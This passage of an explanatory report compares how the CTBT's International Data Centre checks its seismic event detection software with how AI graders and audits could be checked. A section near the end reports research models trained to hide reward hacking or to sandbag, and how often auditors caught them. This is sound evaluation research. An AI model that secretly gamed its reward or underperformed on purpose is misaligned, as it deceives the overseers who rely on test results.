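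They then trained classifiers on data up to October 2022 to predict whether the analysts would keep an event, and tested them on 61,658 events from the following year. They set each classifier to keep 95% of the valid events and compared the percentages of invalid events rejected. A simple classifier that used depth, magnitude and station counts rejected 30%. Adding the fit of the arrival times and amplitudes raised this only to 35%, since GA had already chosen arrivals whose times fitted. When they also included which stations had detected the event and which had not, the figure rose to 59%. The best model, a random forest (which combines many decision trees), reached 72% but is harder to interpret.

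A conference poster by the same group, Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, in *Identifying Misformed Events Using Classification Techniques and Likelihood-Based Model Fit Scores*, shows what happens at different settings:

| Valid events wrongly flagged | False events caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 45% |
| 2.5% | 59% |
| 5% | 72% |
| 10% | 82% |

Out of 1,000 SEL1 entries, about 416 would be valid and 584 would not. At the 5% setting, the classifier would remove about 420 false entries and 21 valid ones, reducing the share of false entries from 58% to 29%. This would save the analysts a lot of work, but losing 21 valid events is a serious drawback for a system whose purpose is to find one rare explosion.

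The scores therefore seem better suited to guiding analysts than to deleting events automatically. Many of the valid events with low scores contained mistakes that an analyst could correct. In some cases, a station that seemed silent had recorded the event, but GA had not assigned its signal correctly. The scores of these events rose substantially after analysts corrected the mistakes.

Cohen and colleagues also deliberately left location out of the final classifier's inputs, even though it might have improved the predictions. A classifier that was more likely to reject events in places without earthquakes would give a state a reason to test there.

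### Events that the analysts missed too

Overlap treats the REB as the correct answer, so it can't reveal events that both the software and the analysts missed. A method called waveform cross-correlation has found many of these. It takes the recording of a known event as a template, slides it along the station's data and calculates how similar the two are at each moment:

CC = Σ(template × data) / √(Σ template² × Σ data²)

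The correlation between two signals is 1 if their shapes are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Events that occur close together produce similar signals at the same station, so a template from one aftershock can reveal another that is otherwise too weak to see. At an array, a correlation of about 0.2 is often enough to detect an event, because ordinary noise averages a few hundredths.

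Bobrov, Coyne and colleagues (2012), who were IDC staff, tested the method in *International Data Centre* on the aftershocks of the magnitude 8.2 earthquake off Sumatra in April 2012. They used recordings the centre had already processed. The REB listed 1,181 aftershocks over 44 days. Using 16 of these as templates at seven arrays, their software generated 4,924 candidate events, of which 2,763 had no counterpart in the REB.

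The analysts didn't have time to check all of these, so they checked a random sample of 250. They confirmed 70 as new events that met the REB criteria and rejected 88. The other 92 belonged to events already in the REB or lay in the tail of a stronger aftershock's signal. Scaling up the 70 gives about 750 missed events, though sampling error alone could put the number anywhere from about 600 to 900. A separate check of every proposal from one template suggested about 600. If the true number was between 600 and 750, the REB contained only 61 to 66% of the aftershocks that this method could find and that met the REB criteria.

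In all their checks, including a separate review of the best-recorded proposals, the analysts confirmed 119 new events and rejected 145. Most of the new events were small, most often between magnitude 3.6 and 3.8. The typical signal-to-noise ratio in ordinary processing was about 2.2, well below the IDC's usual thresholds. But 16 of the missed events had signals at six or seven of the seven arrays, and the largest had a magnitude of 4.95, compared with the 4.08 the IDC measured for North Korea's first nuclear test.

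Bobrov and colleagues call this unacceptable and warn that a state could hide a test among aftershocks. The opportunity would be rare, because the state would need to have a device ready underground and wait for a very large earthquake in a suitable place. Analysts have had better scanning tools since 2018, so the share of missed events may be lower now.

Cross-correlation has also found missed events in smaller sequences. After a magnitude 4.2 earthquake in the North Atlantic, analysts confirmed 26 new events in addition to the 38 in the REB. In an earlier study, *Perspectives of cross correlation in seismic monitoring at the International Data Centre* (2011), an analyst reviewed 40 of 71 proposed events and confirmed 37 as new. The rate for all 71 would probably be lower, because the analyst started with the events that had the most stations. According to Kitov and colleagues, in September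 2016 cross-correlation also found a small aftershock of North Korea's fifth test that automatic processing had missed, and analysts then confirmed it.

Cross-correlation's main limitation is that it needs a template. A nuclear test at a new site might not resemble any earlier event. Bobrov and colleagues suggest adapting templates from elsewhere or calculating artificial ones, but these would need testing first.

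Ordinary processing also misses many events in new places. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) examined 24 events from early 2008 that had no recorded seismic activity within 50 kilometres. SEL3 contained only six of them. An experimental program called SIGVISA, which works from the recordings themselves rather than from a list of detections, also found six when set to be as precise as SEL3. At a more sensitive setting, it found six that every other system using IMS data had missed. The sample is small, but events of this kind matter most for the treaty.

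### Measuring the errors of an AI grader

A body that tests declared models could calculate the same two percentages for its automated graders. Overlap would be the share of the reviewers' findings that the grader had reported. Inconsistency would be the share of the grader's findings that the reviewers did not accept. Machine-learning researchers usually report *recall*, which is the same as overlap, and *precision*, which is 100% minus inconsistency. In these terms, SEL3 had a recall of about 70% and a precision of about 44%.

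Researchers have compared AI graders with human readers in individual studies, but no testing body appears to publish such figures routinely. A single study measures how one grader did on one set of transcripts, so it doesn't show whether the grader still works after the body changes its tests or a developer submits a new kind of model. The IDC can recalculate its figures every month because its analysts review every SEL3 event anyway, and the database keeps both the automatic and reviewed versions.

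Overlap is harder to measure. If reviewers read only the transcripts that the grader flags, they will never find the dangerous performances it missed, and its overlap will appear to be 100%. They would also need to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. If they read 300 and found no dangerous performances, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged transcripts contained one. But with 100,000 unflagged transcripts, that would still allow for almost 1,000 missed cases. Random reading alone is therefore a weak safeguard against rare failures, and reviewers would also need ways to search for likely ones, as analysts do with their scanning tools.

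Evidence from silent stations also has a rough counterpart in AI testing. A grader might report that a model stole a file from a well-defended network when the same model failed on several easier networks. The finding might be correct, but a reviewer should check whether the grader misread the transcript or somebody left a password in the test files. The body's software could flag such patterns automatically, but it should probably not delete the findings, for the same reason as in Vienna.

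The body would also have to record why reviewers rejected a finding. They may agree that a model stole the file once but reject the finding because the rules require success on at least two different tests. If the database records this the same way as a theft that never happened, the grader will look less accurate than it is, and a real warning about the model will be hard to find later.

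## Checking the system against explosions of known time and place

Cross-correlation can find events that the software and the analysts both missed, but it can't show whether the events they listed are in the right place. Analysts correct the software's arrival times, but the software and the analysts use the same tables of wave travel times. If the tables are wrong for some region, they will agree on the same wrong location.

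Small residuals don't rule out an error in the location. Suppose an earthquake's waves travel at 8 kilometres per second and, because of unusually slow rock, reach every station to the east one second later than the tables predict, but reach stations to the west on time. The software can remove the discrepancy by moving the event 4 kilometres west and its origin time half a second later. All the residuals are then close to zero, but the location is wrong by 4 kilometres.

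This kind of error is detectable only for events whose positions are known from another source. Such events can also show whether the IDC's 90% error ellipses contain the true location 90% of the time. In 2013, researchers used ground truth to compare GA, NET-VISA and the analysts.

### What counts as ground truth

The International Seismological Centre's *IASPEI Ground Truth (GT) reference events* is the main public list, with 80,019 earthquakes and explosions from 1959 to 2022. The centre grades each event by how accurately its epicentre (the point on the surface above the source) is known. The true epicentre of a GT5 event should lie within 5 kilometres of the listed one, with 95% confidence. For GT2 and GT1 events, the distances are 2 kilometres and 1 kilometre. GT0 positions are practically exact.

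GT0 events are mostly explosions that people set off at a chosen place and time. GT1 and GT2 events are typically mine blasts or rock bursts located using satellite images or sensors inside the mine. Most GT5 events are earthquakes. Nobody knows an earthquake's position in advance, so it qualifies only if enough nearby stations surround it.

Gallacher, Garth and colleagues (2025), in *Revising the Seismic Ground Truth Reference Event Identification Criteria*, rewrote the rules for these earthquakes:

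| Requirement | Rule since 2009 | Rule since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Close stations | One within 10 km | One within 10 km, or five within 150 km that recorded both P and S waves |
| Secondary gap | Under 160° | At most 210° |
| Spread of stations | ΔU under 0.36 | CPQ of at least 0.4 |
| Long half-axis of the error ellipse | At most 5 km | At most 5 km |
| Depth | Calculated, not assumed | Calculated, and at most 35 km |

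The secondary gap is the widest angle without a station, as seen from the event, after removing whichever station makes that angle largest. The Cyclic Polygon Quotient (CPQ) measures how well the stations surround the event. It places each station on a circle according to its direction, joins neighbouring points with straight lines and divides the area of the resulting polygon by the area of the circle:

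CPQ = (1/2π) × Σ sin(angle between neighbouring stations)

Five evenly spaced stations score 0.76. Five stations spread evenly over half the circle score 0.45, which is enough, but they fail the other test because losing the station at either end would leave a gap of 225°.

The older measure, ΔU, compared the stations' directions with a perfectly even arrangement, so adding stations could disqualify an event. A small New Zealand earthquake in 2018 qualified with 32 stations and a ΔU of 0.293. Including the 114 other stations nearby would have filled gaps in the coverage but raised ΔU to 0.465, too high to qualify. A seismologist could therefore have "created" a ground-truth event by leaving out good recordings.

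To test the new rules, Gallacher and colleagues located 133 explosions of known position a total of 124,811 times, each time with a random selection of nearby stations. Of these results, 10,019 met the two rules on station directions, and 93.2% of those were within 5 kilometres of the true position, slightly short of the 95% required for GT5. The error ellipse was a better guide, because when its long half-axis was under 5 kilometres, only 2.8% of the locations were wrong by more than 5 kilometres. However, the stations in those cases surrounded the explosion much more completely than the new rules require.

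The revision enlarged the list more than sixfold, from 12,278 events. According to the International Seismological Centre's *Preliminary Ground Truth (GT) reference events (Proposed)*, it also removed 3,724 events, about 30% of the old list, because they no longer met the criteria. The location of a GT5 earthquake is a very good seismic estimate rather than an independently observed fact, and whether it qualifies as GT5 depends on rules that seismologists have checked against a much smaller number of explosions.

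### The Dead Sea shots of 1999

The Geophysical Institute of Israel set off three chemical explosions about 70 metres below the surface of the Dead Sea in November 1999, mainly to measure how long seismic waves take to reach stations in the region. The charges were 500, 2,060 and 5,000 kilograms. The institute timed the shots to within 5 milliseconds, as Gitterman and Shapira report in *Audio-Visual and Hydroacoustic Observations of the Dead Sea Calibration Experiment*. Satellite positioning was accurate to a few metres, but underwater currents could move the charges around their anchors, so the institute put the uncertainty in their location at about 50 metres.

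Eight IMS stations recorded the largest shot, including one in Russia more than 5,000 kilometres away, although the planners had expected a maximum range of about 2,600 kilometres. Some closer stations detected no signal, which a simple rule based on distance would not have predicted. Gitterman and Shapira (2001) report in *Dead Sea gives life to a unique seismic calibration experiment* that the estimated location was 2.3 kilometres from the true one.

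A known origin gives a travel-time correction by subtraction:

correction = observed travel time − predicted travel time

The largest shot went off at 0.795 seconds past 15:00 GMT. Suppose a station 400 kilometres away recorded the first P wave at 58.4 seconds past 15:00. The wave took 57.6 seconds, which is typical for that distance in this region. If the tables predicted 56.6 seconds, the correction would be +1.0 second, and the software would add it to the predicted travel time whenever it used that station to locate another event near the Dead Sea.

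In *Analysis of the November 1999 Dead Sea Calibration Shots*, Rodgers, Myers and colleagues tested this by using each of the two larger shots to correct the location of the other. They used regional stations, most of them outside the IMS, and compared two methods. One gave every station its own correction, as in the example. The other, called kriging, fitted a smooth surface through the corrections of neighbouring stations.

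| Distance from the true position | 10 November shot | 11 November shot |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.19 km | 5.39 km |
| Separate correction for each station | 5.39 km | 3.11 km |
| Smoothed corrections | 0.5 km | 2.5 km |

The separate corrections made one location much worse. At a few stations, analysts had picked the arrival times inconsistently between the two shots, and the correction carried the error from one shot to the other. Smoothing reduced the influence of these stations. The test was also about as easy as it could be, because the two shots were only about 125 metres apart. An event 200 kilometres away would send its waves through different rock, so the same corrections would be less reliable.

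Ground truth can also contain errors. Rodgers and colleagues' table gives the time of the 10 November shot as 13:59:52.21, while the institute that fired it gives 13:59:58.21. This is probably a typing error, since the travel times they calculated for the two shots match closely. But a P wave covers more than 40 kilometres in six seconds, so anyone who used the wrong time for calibration would get very inaccurate corrections.

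### The Sayarim shots of 2009 and 2011

Infrasound is harder to calibrate because the air changes from day to day. *Infrasound Calibration in the Eastern Mediterranean* (Coyne, Given and colleagues, 2011) described the IDC's routine global analysis of infrasound as still "in its infancy", with a ground-truth collection that had only begun to form.

The Israeli institute fired 82 tonnes of explosives at the Sayarim military range in the Negev desert on 26 August 2009. In January 2011 it fired 10 and then 102 tonnes there, this time jointly with the CTBTO. For the 2011 shots, teams set up about 20 temporary infrasound arrays in the surrounding countries.

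In 2009, two IMS stations, one in Germany and one in Tunisia, recorded the sound (Gitterman 2010, *Sayarim Infrasound Calibration Explosion provides first GT0 dataset for CTBTO*), but none to the east did. In 2011, stations in Kazakhstan, Russia and Mongolia recorded the larger shot, up to 6,250 kilometres away, but none at regional distances to the west did. Gitterman, Given and colleagues, in *Large-Scale Controlled Surface Explosions at Sayarim, Israel, at Different Weather Patterns*, attribute this reversal to winds 40 to 60 kilometres up, which blow westward over the Negev in summer and generally eastward in winter. The winter winds are less stable. If the team had fired a week earlier, during a disturbance in the stratosphere, stations across Europe and the Middle East would probably have recorded the explosion too.

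Under the event definition criteria, the 2009 explosion, detected by two infrasound stations, would have scored at most 3.6 on infrasound alone and been left out of the REB. The 2011 explosion, detected by three, could have scored 5.4 and been included. Both had a force of roughly 80 to 100 tonnes of TNT, and the difference in their scores was mostly due to the weather.

A fixed correction like the one for the Dead Sea would therefore not work for infrasound. The shots can instead improve the models that predict how sound travels through a particular day's winds. Fee, Waxler and colleagues (2013), in *Overview of the 2009 and 2011 Sayarim Infrasound Calibration Experiments*, found that these models predicted one set of arrivals in 2009 well but missed a second set entirely. They attribute this to atmospheric features too fine for the models to include.

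The explosions' force was also less certain than their position. For the 102-tonne shot, readings from pressure gauges a few hundred metres away gave 78 tonnes of TNT by one method and 121 by another. Gitterman and colleagues preferred the lower figure because it was calculated from the whole pressure pulse rather than its peak.

### The Nevada shot of 2023

US national laboratories set off 13,580 kilograms of chemical explosive in a tunnel at the Nevada test site on 18 October 2023. The explosion, called PE1-A, was meant mainly to find out which signals distinguish a chemical explosion from a nuclear one, and less to calibrate particular stations. Researchers can compare its signals with recordings of the site's earlier nuclear tests. Myers, Abbott and colleagues (2024) report in *A multi-Physics Experiment for Low-Yield Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* that seismometers recorded the explosion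 out to at least 300 kilometres away.

The team had packed sand around the charge so that its energy passed efficiently into the rock. It planned two more explosions of the same size for 2026 and 2027, in chambers with radii of 11 and 3.8 metres. An air-filled chamber weakens the seismic signal, an effect known as decoupling, which a state could use to hide a test. Because the charges are identical, comparing the explosions should show how much each chamber weakens the signal.

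Junor (2025), in *signatures of underground chemical explosions*, found that the orientation of the first electromagnetic signal from PE1-A didn't match the prediction of a simple model of how the hot, expanding gas disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. The team had also packed radioactive xenon in with the explosive as a tracer. Foxe, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reports that sensors 3.5 kilometres away detected the xenon after it escaped through the tunnel.

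### Where calibration stops

The size of a charge is a poor guide to the strength of its seismic signal. Five tonnes under the Dead Sea produced a magnitude of about 4, and 102 tonnes on the ground at Sayarim produced a local magnitude of 2.8. *Seismic DAS observations of a large underground chemical explosion in dry tuff* (2025) reports a magnitude of only 1.7 for PE1-A, which was equivalent to 16.3 tonnes of TNT. The magnitude scales differ somewhat, but far too little to explain these results. Water transmits an explosion's energy very efficiently, while a charge on the surface loses most of it to the air. A calibration shot is therefore most informative about explosions in similar surroundings.

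Explosions of independently known position are also few. Gallacher and colleagues note that they come from a small number of sites, mostly remote and near the surface. This means they can't test how well a system measures depth. Earthquakes extend the coverage, but they qualify only if at least five stations lie within 150 kilometres, which rules out most of the open ocean. In *Reference Event List (GT) for monitoring purposes*, Lentas, Bondar and colleagues found poor coverage of the southern hemisphere in an earlier version of the list. The 2025 rules have improved the list's geographic coverage, but a state hiding a test would presumably still choose a place far from any dense network of stations.

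Chemical explosions are good substitutes for nuclear ones when measuring travel times, because the waves take the same path whatever caused them. They are much weaker evidence of whether the system can identify a nuclear explosion, since they produce no fission products and release their energy differently. North Korea's six tests are the only known nuclear explosions of this century, and outsiders had to work out their locations afterwards.

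Calibration explosions also take place under unusually helpful conditions. In Israel, the organisers announced the shots, shared the exact times and set up extra sensors. Somebody violating the treaty would do none of this, and might test in a decoupling chamber or during the days after a large earthquake. Calibration can show that the IDC locates a clear signal accurately, but not that it would detect one that somebody had tried to hide.

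### AI models with a planted property

Agreement between graders and human reviewers is equally weak evidence in AI testing. If both assume that a model can't do a task it failed, both will miss a model that failed on purpose. The closest equivalent to a calibration explosion is a model that researchers have trained to have a known hidden property. Such models are often called "model organisms".

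Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran such an experiment in 2025. One group trained a model to exploit known flaws in the software that scores answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams then examined the model without knowing what it had been trained to do. Three teams found the behaviour. The fourth team did not; it could only exchange messages with the model and had no access to its training data or its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Later that year, Anthropic tried an automated auditor on the same model. The auditor succeeded in a small minority of single attempts, and less than half the time when it pooled the results of many attempts.

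The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a similar exercise on sandbagging in 2025. One team trained several models to underperform, and another team couldn't reliably tell them apart from ordinary models. A small amount of extra training brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so using it as a detector would cause false alarms.

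AuditBench, a larger set of test models, followed in 2026 with several dozen models and more than a dozen kinds of planted behaviour. An automated auditor's success rate in finding the behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers had trained it into the model. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the auditor reach the right answer.

An inspecting body could use models with a planted property to measure how often its methods find that property and how much access its inspectors need. If it included ordinary models without the property, it could also measure false alarms. But planted properties are substitutes, as chemical explosions are for nuclear ones. A property that develops by accident during ordinary training may leave different traces, and a developer who wanted to deceive inspectors could train a model to evade their published tests.

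Corrections would be riskier for AI tests than in seismology. Suppose a planted model can solve 80% of a set of tasks but deliberately solves only 50% in the test. The body knows that its test can understate ability by 30 percentage points, but it shouldn't add 30 points to every other model's score. The Dead Sea corrections worked because the second explosion was in almost the same place as the first. Nobody yet has a good way to measure whether two models are similar enough for a correction from one to apply to the other.

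One practical advantage of planted models over explosions is that nobody needs to announce them. The body could regularly submit some under false names alongside the declared models, so that its graders and reviewers treat them like any others. It would probably need developers' help to make them, because inspectors who find a planted property in a small, old model might still miss it in a new and much more capable one.

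## How new software is accepted into operations

Calibration explosions test a program on only a few known events. Before the IDC puts a new program into daily use, it also has to check how the program handles routine data. The best-documented example is NET-VISA, which does the same job as GA. The IDC reran old data through it, let analysts try it, and then ran it beside GA on the same signals.

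### Trials before the treaty

Seismologists began work on a monitoring system in 1976, two decades before the test-ban treaty, when the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how states could exchange seismic data. The group ran three technical tests. In the first, in 1984, participants mainly exchanged measurements taken from their recordings, such as arrival times, over the network that weather services used. In 1991 they exchanged recordings as well, and experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington processed them. The last test, GSETT-3, began full operation in 1995 with a single prototype data centre near Washington, which produced bulletins while diplomats negotiated the treaty.

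The negotiators therefore knew roughly what a data centre could do when they wrote one into the treaty. The drawback was that some of the prototype's working rules became permanent. The IDC still applies event definition criteria that Nikolova and Spiliopoulos (2023) trace to GSETT-3.

### What the IDC wanted to replace

GA also dates from the 1990s, and it has run in Vienna since 2001 with only minor changes. *Perspectives of cross correlation in seismic monitoring at the International Data Centre* describes its search. For each cell of its grid, GA starts from the signals at the nearest station, predicts when waves from that cell should have reached other stations and adds the detections that fit. It then chooses between overlapping candidate events using many settings that are slow and difficult to tune.

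In March 2009 the CTBTO held a workshop on whether machine learning could improve the IDC's processing. The workshop led to a two-stage project. The first program, NET-VISA, would take the same detections as GA and produce the same kind of list. The second, SIGVISA, would work directly from the recordings.

NET-VISA was much easier to test because it takes the same input as GA and produces the same kind of output. If the two programs receive identical detections but produce different lists, the difference must come from how they group the detections.

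### How NET-VISA scores an event

NET-VISA uses the same travel-time tables as GA but compares two explanations for each group of signals. In one, an event happened and caused them. In the other, there was no event, and the signals are either noise or coda, the trailing vibrations after an earlier wave. The score is the ratio of the two probabilities:

score = P(signals, with the event) / P(signals, without the event)

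A simplified example shows how the score builds up. An array picks up 200 stray signals a day, or 0.0023 per second. It would detect an event of the candidate's size and location 80% of the time. NET-VISA describes errors in arrival times with a Laplace distribution:

f(x) = (1/2b) × exp(−|x|/b)

Here x is the difference between the observed and predicted arrival times, and b is the typical size of that difference at this station. If b is 1 second and the signal arrives half a second late, f is about 0.30 per second. The signal is then (0.8 × 0.30) / 0.0023, or roughly 105, times as probable with the event as without it.

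Three such arrays give a combined factor of about 1.15 million. If the odds of an event at that place and time were 1 to 100,000 before any signal arrived, the score is about 11.5. NET-VISA discards events that score below one, so it keeps this one. But if a fourth station had a 98% chance of detecting the event and recorded nothing, the score would fall to 0.23 and NET-VISA would discard it. The real calculation also includes direction, slowness and amplitude.

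NET-VISA builds starting events by treating each detection as a possible P wave, rather than by searching a grid. It then improves these events in alternating steps. One step moves signals between events. Another tries 100 random changes to an event's location, depth, time and magnitude, and keeps the best. The location can move by up to 2 degrees and the time by up to 5 seconds.

Values such as b come from the analysts' own work. Each week, the software recalculates the typical errors in time, direction, slowness and amplitude from the latest 60 days of the LEB. The initial odds come from a fixed map of where earthquakes happen, based on ten years of data from the International Seismological Centre. The values for underwater and atmospheric sound are also fixed.

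### From offline tests to daily use

In an early trial reported in 2012, analysts reviewed 27 hours of NET-VISA's results alongside SEL3. They found that NET-VISA missed fewer events than SEL3 and attached more stations to those it detected.

The IDC then reran all of 2013, including the requests for auxiliary data. NET-VISA produced 62,487 events, compared with 54,327 in SEL3 and 42,782 in the LEB. Its list matched the REB better than SEL3 did on both overlap and inconsistency. Such a rerun needs hardly any extra work from analysts, because they have already reviewed the year's events.

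The IDC also compared the 2013 lists with ground-truth events located to within 5 kilometres. NET-VISA found more of them than either SEL3 or the analysts. Twenty events were in both NET-VISA's list and the LEB but not in SEL3, and eight were only in the LEB. The published count of events that only NET-VISA found is 93, but the count of events in all three lists is also given as 93. One of the two may be a misprint, so the exact size of NET-VISA's advantage is uncertain.

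Two analysts next tried a "NET-VISA button", which showed them proposals that were not already in the bulletin. They used it in two slightly different ways:

| | Added to the finished bulletin | Added before scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Days of data | 3 | 5 |
| Events proposed | 116 | 177 |
| Accepted for the LEB | 42 (36%) | 75 (42%) |
| Of these, good enough for the REB | 6 | 33 |

For the three-day trial, the analysts started from the finished LEB, so GA, the scanning tools and the original analysts had missed all 42 events. That is 14 a day, of which only two met the REB criteria. For the five-day trial, the IDC first removed the events that analysts had found by scanning, to see how many NET-VISA would recover. This setup is closer to how analysts would use it in practice. In both trials, analysts rejected more than half of the proposals, about 20 to 25 a day.

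In July 2017 the IDC began producing a parallel automatic list, called VSEL3, from the primary seismic stations. At first only two analysts used it, experimentally. All analysts have used it since January 2018. From June 2018 NET-VISA received the same detections as SEL3 from all the seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations. Analysts review SEL3 first and then look at VSEL3's additional events together with the scanning tool's suggestions.

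The IDC compared both lists with the REB from July 2018 to July 2019. The last two rows below follow from the percentages if each automatic event matches at most one REB event.

| | SEL3 (GA) | VSEL3 (NET-VISA) |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 69.75% | 86.36% |
| Inconsistency | 55.90% | 52.54% |
| REB events missed, per 100 | 30 | 14 |
| Entries without an REB match, per 100 REB events | 88 | 96 |

NET-VISA missed fewer than half as many REB events as GA. It produced slightly more unmatched entries, but they made up a smaller share of its list because the list was longer.

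This comparison makes NET-VISA look better than it would against an independent bulletin, because analysts were already adding its proposals to the REB. Each event that they accepted this way counted as a match for VSEL3 and usually as a miss for SEL3. The comparison also put NET-VISA at a disadvantage, because the IDC still requested auxiliary data only for events that GA had found. NET-VISA therefore lacked recordings that the IDC might have requested based on NET-VISA's own early list. The rerun of 2013 avoided the first problem, because analysts had finished that year's bulletin before NET-VISA could influence it.

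NET-VISA had a smaller effect on the analysts' bulletin (LEB) than the difference in overlap might suggest. The LEB had 4.6% more events in the 1,200 days after mid-January 2018 than in the 1,200 days before NET-VISA entered routine use. The number of events that analysts found by scanning, including those NET-VISA proposed, rose by 17.9%. Analysts had already been finding many of the events that GA missed, so NET-VISA helped partly by finding them sooner.

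### Why GA still makes the official list

*Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* reported in 2017 that NET-VISA had been proposed as the new production system. Accounts from the CTBTO's September 2025 conference still did not describe a full replacement. Ali and Alamneh list NET-VISA among the analysts' scanning tools and recommend integrating it into automatic processing. However, the abstract of *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) states that NET-VISA's events "are added to" the Standard Event Lists, which may refer to the parallel list or to analysts adding the events during review. No public announcement of a replacement seems to have followed, so GA most likely still makes SEL3 in 2026, with NET-VISA running beside it.

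The event definition criteria probably explain part of the delay. In a 2021 test of the full sequence of automatic lists, Nikolova and Spiliopoulos found that NET-VISA again did better than GA but created some events that did not meet the criteria. Applying the criteria to its output reduced its performance by 5%. In 2023, Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues were still testing a version for the full sequence, with an analyst reviewing the results.

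Other new software has also taken years. Arnal, Zachar and colleagues, in *Progress on the modernization of the IDC seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound data*, describe a modernization effort that began about ten years earlier because the old code had become brittle and expensive to maintain. In December 2021, NORSAR gave the IDC a prototype of a program for threshold monitoring, which estimates how small an event the network could detect. The program entered internal operation in January 2025. Groups of testers try new releases before the IDC adopts them. A new location program needs its own validation plan, partly because the automatic software and the analysts should get consistent locations from the same signals, so replacing one program can mean changing both the automatic software and the analysts' tools.

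States can try NET-VISA without waiting for the IDC to finish. The free software package for national data centres includes a version of it, according to *IDC Software for NDCs, Status and Future* by Keda, Graham and Villagrán. A national centre can use this version to build its own event list and check for events missing from the official lists.

### Learning from the analysts who judge it

NET-VISA learns from the LEB, and the IDC then judges it by how well it agrees with the LEB and REB. If analysts regularly make a particular mistake in these bulletins, the program could learn to repeat it and score better for doing so.

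The trial results count against much of this objection. NET-VISA learns measurement errors rather than a list of correct events, and applies what it learned to new signals, so it can find events that the analysts missed. The 42 additional events from the three-day trial show that it does. The ground-truth comparison adds evidence from outside the IDC. *Evaluation and comparison of the results of the NET-VISA seismic event association* also used bulletins from the International Seismological Centre and the China Earthquake Networks Center, and NET-VISA was generally better than GA there too, although it missed some events that GA had found.

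These checks are still not fully independent. The International Seismological Centre supplied both the ground-truth events and the earthquake data behind NET-VISA's map. Most ground-truth earthquakes occur where earlier ones did, which is where the map helps. The analysts who confirmed NET-VISA's extra events also knew that software had proposed them, so they may have been somewhat more willing to accept a doubtful one.

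Shashkin and colleagues report that experts worried an error during a weekly learning update could disrupt operations. They therefore tested values based on about ten years of data, which would stay fixed for a year or more. In an eight-week test, overlap with the LEB rose slightly, from 77% to 78%. If longer tests confirm this, fixed values would be preferable for a treaty body, because a state could check them once and know that they hadn't changed since. However, they would adapt more slowly when somebody replaces or moves a station's equipment.

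### Explosions in quiet regions

The map of past earthquakes creates a more serious problem, because it lowers the scores of events in regions where earthquakes are rare. In the simplified example, signals at three arrays gave an event a score of 11.5 when the initial odds were 1 to 100,000. In a region with hardly any earthquakes, the odds might be 1 to 10 million, so the same signals would score about 0.12 and NET-VISA would discard the event. A state could exploit this by testing in such a region. Cohen and colleagues' classifier avoids this risk by ignoring location.

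NET-VISA's developers anticipated this by building the map from past earthquakes plus a small uniform probability everywhere, so that no location is impossible. The IDC also points to North Korea's test of February 2013, which received a total score of 821.5, including −12.7 for its location. Location scores are logarithms of probabilities, and the total appears to be on the same scale. With the lowest location score among the events from the 2013 rerun, −23.8, the North Korean test would still have scored about 810.

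This is good evidence that NET-VISA would not miss a clearly recorded explosion, but much weaker evidence that it would not miss a small one. In the simplified example, each array adds about 4.7 on this logarithmic scale. The best and worst location scores in the 2013 data, −4.4 and −23.8, differ by 19.4, about as much as four arrays add. An explosion that only three or four arrays record could therefore be accepted if it happened near Japan but rejected in a region without earthquakes.

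Arora, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Uniform Prior and Event Definition Criteria*, tried removing the map and treating all locations as equally likely. NET-VISA then found more of the events in the LEB and REB, so the map does suppress some real events. But it also created a very large number of spurious events, so removing the map everywhere would give analysts too many to review. Applying the event definition criteria as well brought the spurious events under control, but the results were slightly worse than those of the existing version.

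Spiliopoulos and Nikolova found that in parts of Australia, NET-VISA detected more mining explosions than were in the automatic list used to prepare a reviewed bulletin. This is encouraging because much of Australia has few earthquakes. However, their test included stations outside the treaty's network, the IMS, so it doesn't show how NET-VISA would have performed with IMS stations alone.

Overlap can't settle the question, because very few events happen in isolated places. Up to September 2011, only 3,618 of about 250,000 shallow REB events had no other REB event within 50 kilometres. A program could miss all of these and lose only 1.4 percentage points of overlap. The IDC would need to test quiet regions separately, for example by adding the signals of small artificial events to real data and counting how many NET-VISA recovers. It could also keep the map for most of the world and, for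 regions with few earthquakes, show analysts a second set of candidates built without the map.

### The price of a missed event

A program that finds more real events usually creates more false ones too, so its designers need a way to weigh missed events against false ones. When the IDC chose how much past data NET-VISA should learn from, it counted a missed event ten times as heavily as a false one, and 60 days gave the lowest weighted total of missed and false events. Shashkin and colleagues use roughly the same ratio in a newer measure called "mismatch", reasoning that missing a real event can be far worse than checking a few doubtful ones.

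This is partly a policy choice, because seismologists can measure how many extra false events a setting produces but not how much missing a nuclear test should matter to a state. The ratio also weights all missed events equally, so a missed aftershock off Japan counts as much as a missed event near a former test site.

The choice makes no difference to the comparison between GA and NET-VISA. Using the numbers per 100 REB events from the table above:

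cost = (ratio × missed events) + unmatched entries

Counting a missed event as ten false ones gives a weighted error of about 391 for GA and 232 for NET-VISA. With equal weights, the figures are 119 and 109. GA has the lower error only if a missed event counts for less than 0.43 of a false one, which would be unacceptable for monitoring a test ban.

The ratio matters much more for how NET-VISA is set up. A state that considered one missed event as bad as 100 false ones might want the version without the earthquake map, despite the extra work. A data centre with too few analysts would prefer a lower ratio. Experts meeting alongside the CTBTO's Working Group B, where states discuss technical verification, commented on NET-VISA from 2011 to 2019, so states had a chance to raise such concerns. It would be better still if states explicitly agreed on the ratio and set separate values for places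 or types of event they consider more important.

### How METR corrected its time horizons

AI testing organisations also revise their methods, usually much faster than the IDC. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, reports a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

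p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The value of β has a large effect on the results. A model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on three-hour tasks if β were 1, but if β were 0.6, it would reach that rate only on tasks of about 70 minutes.

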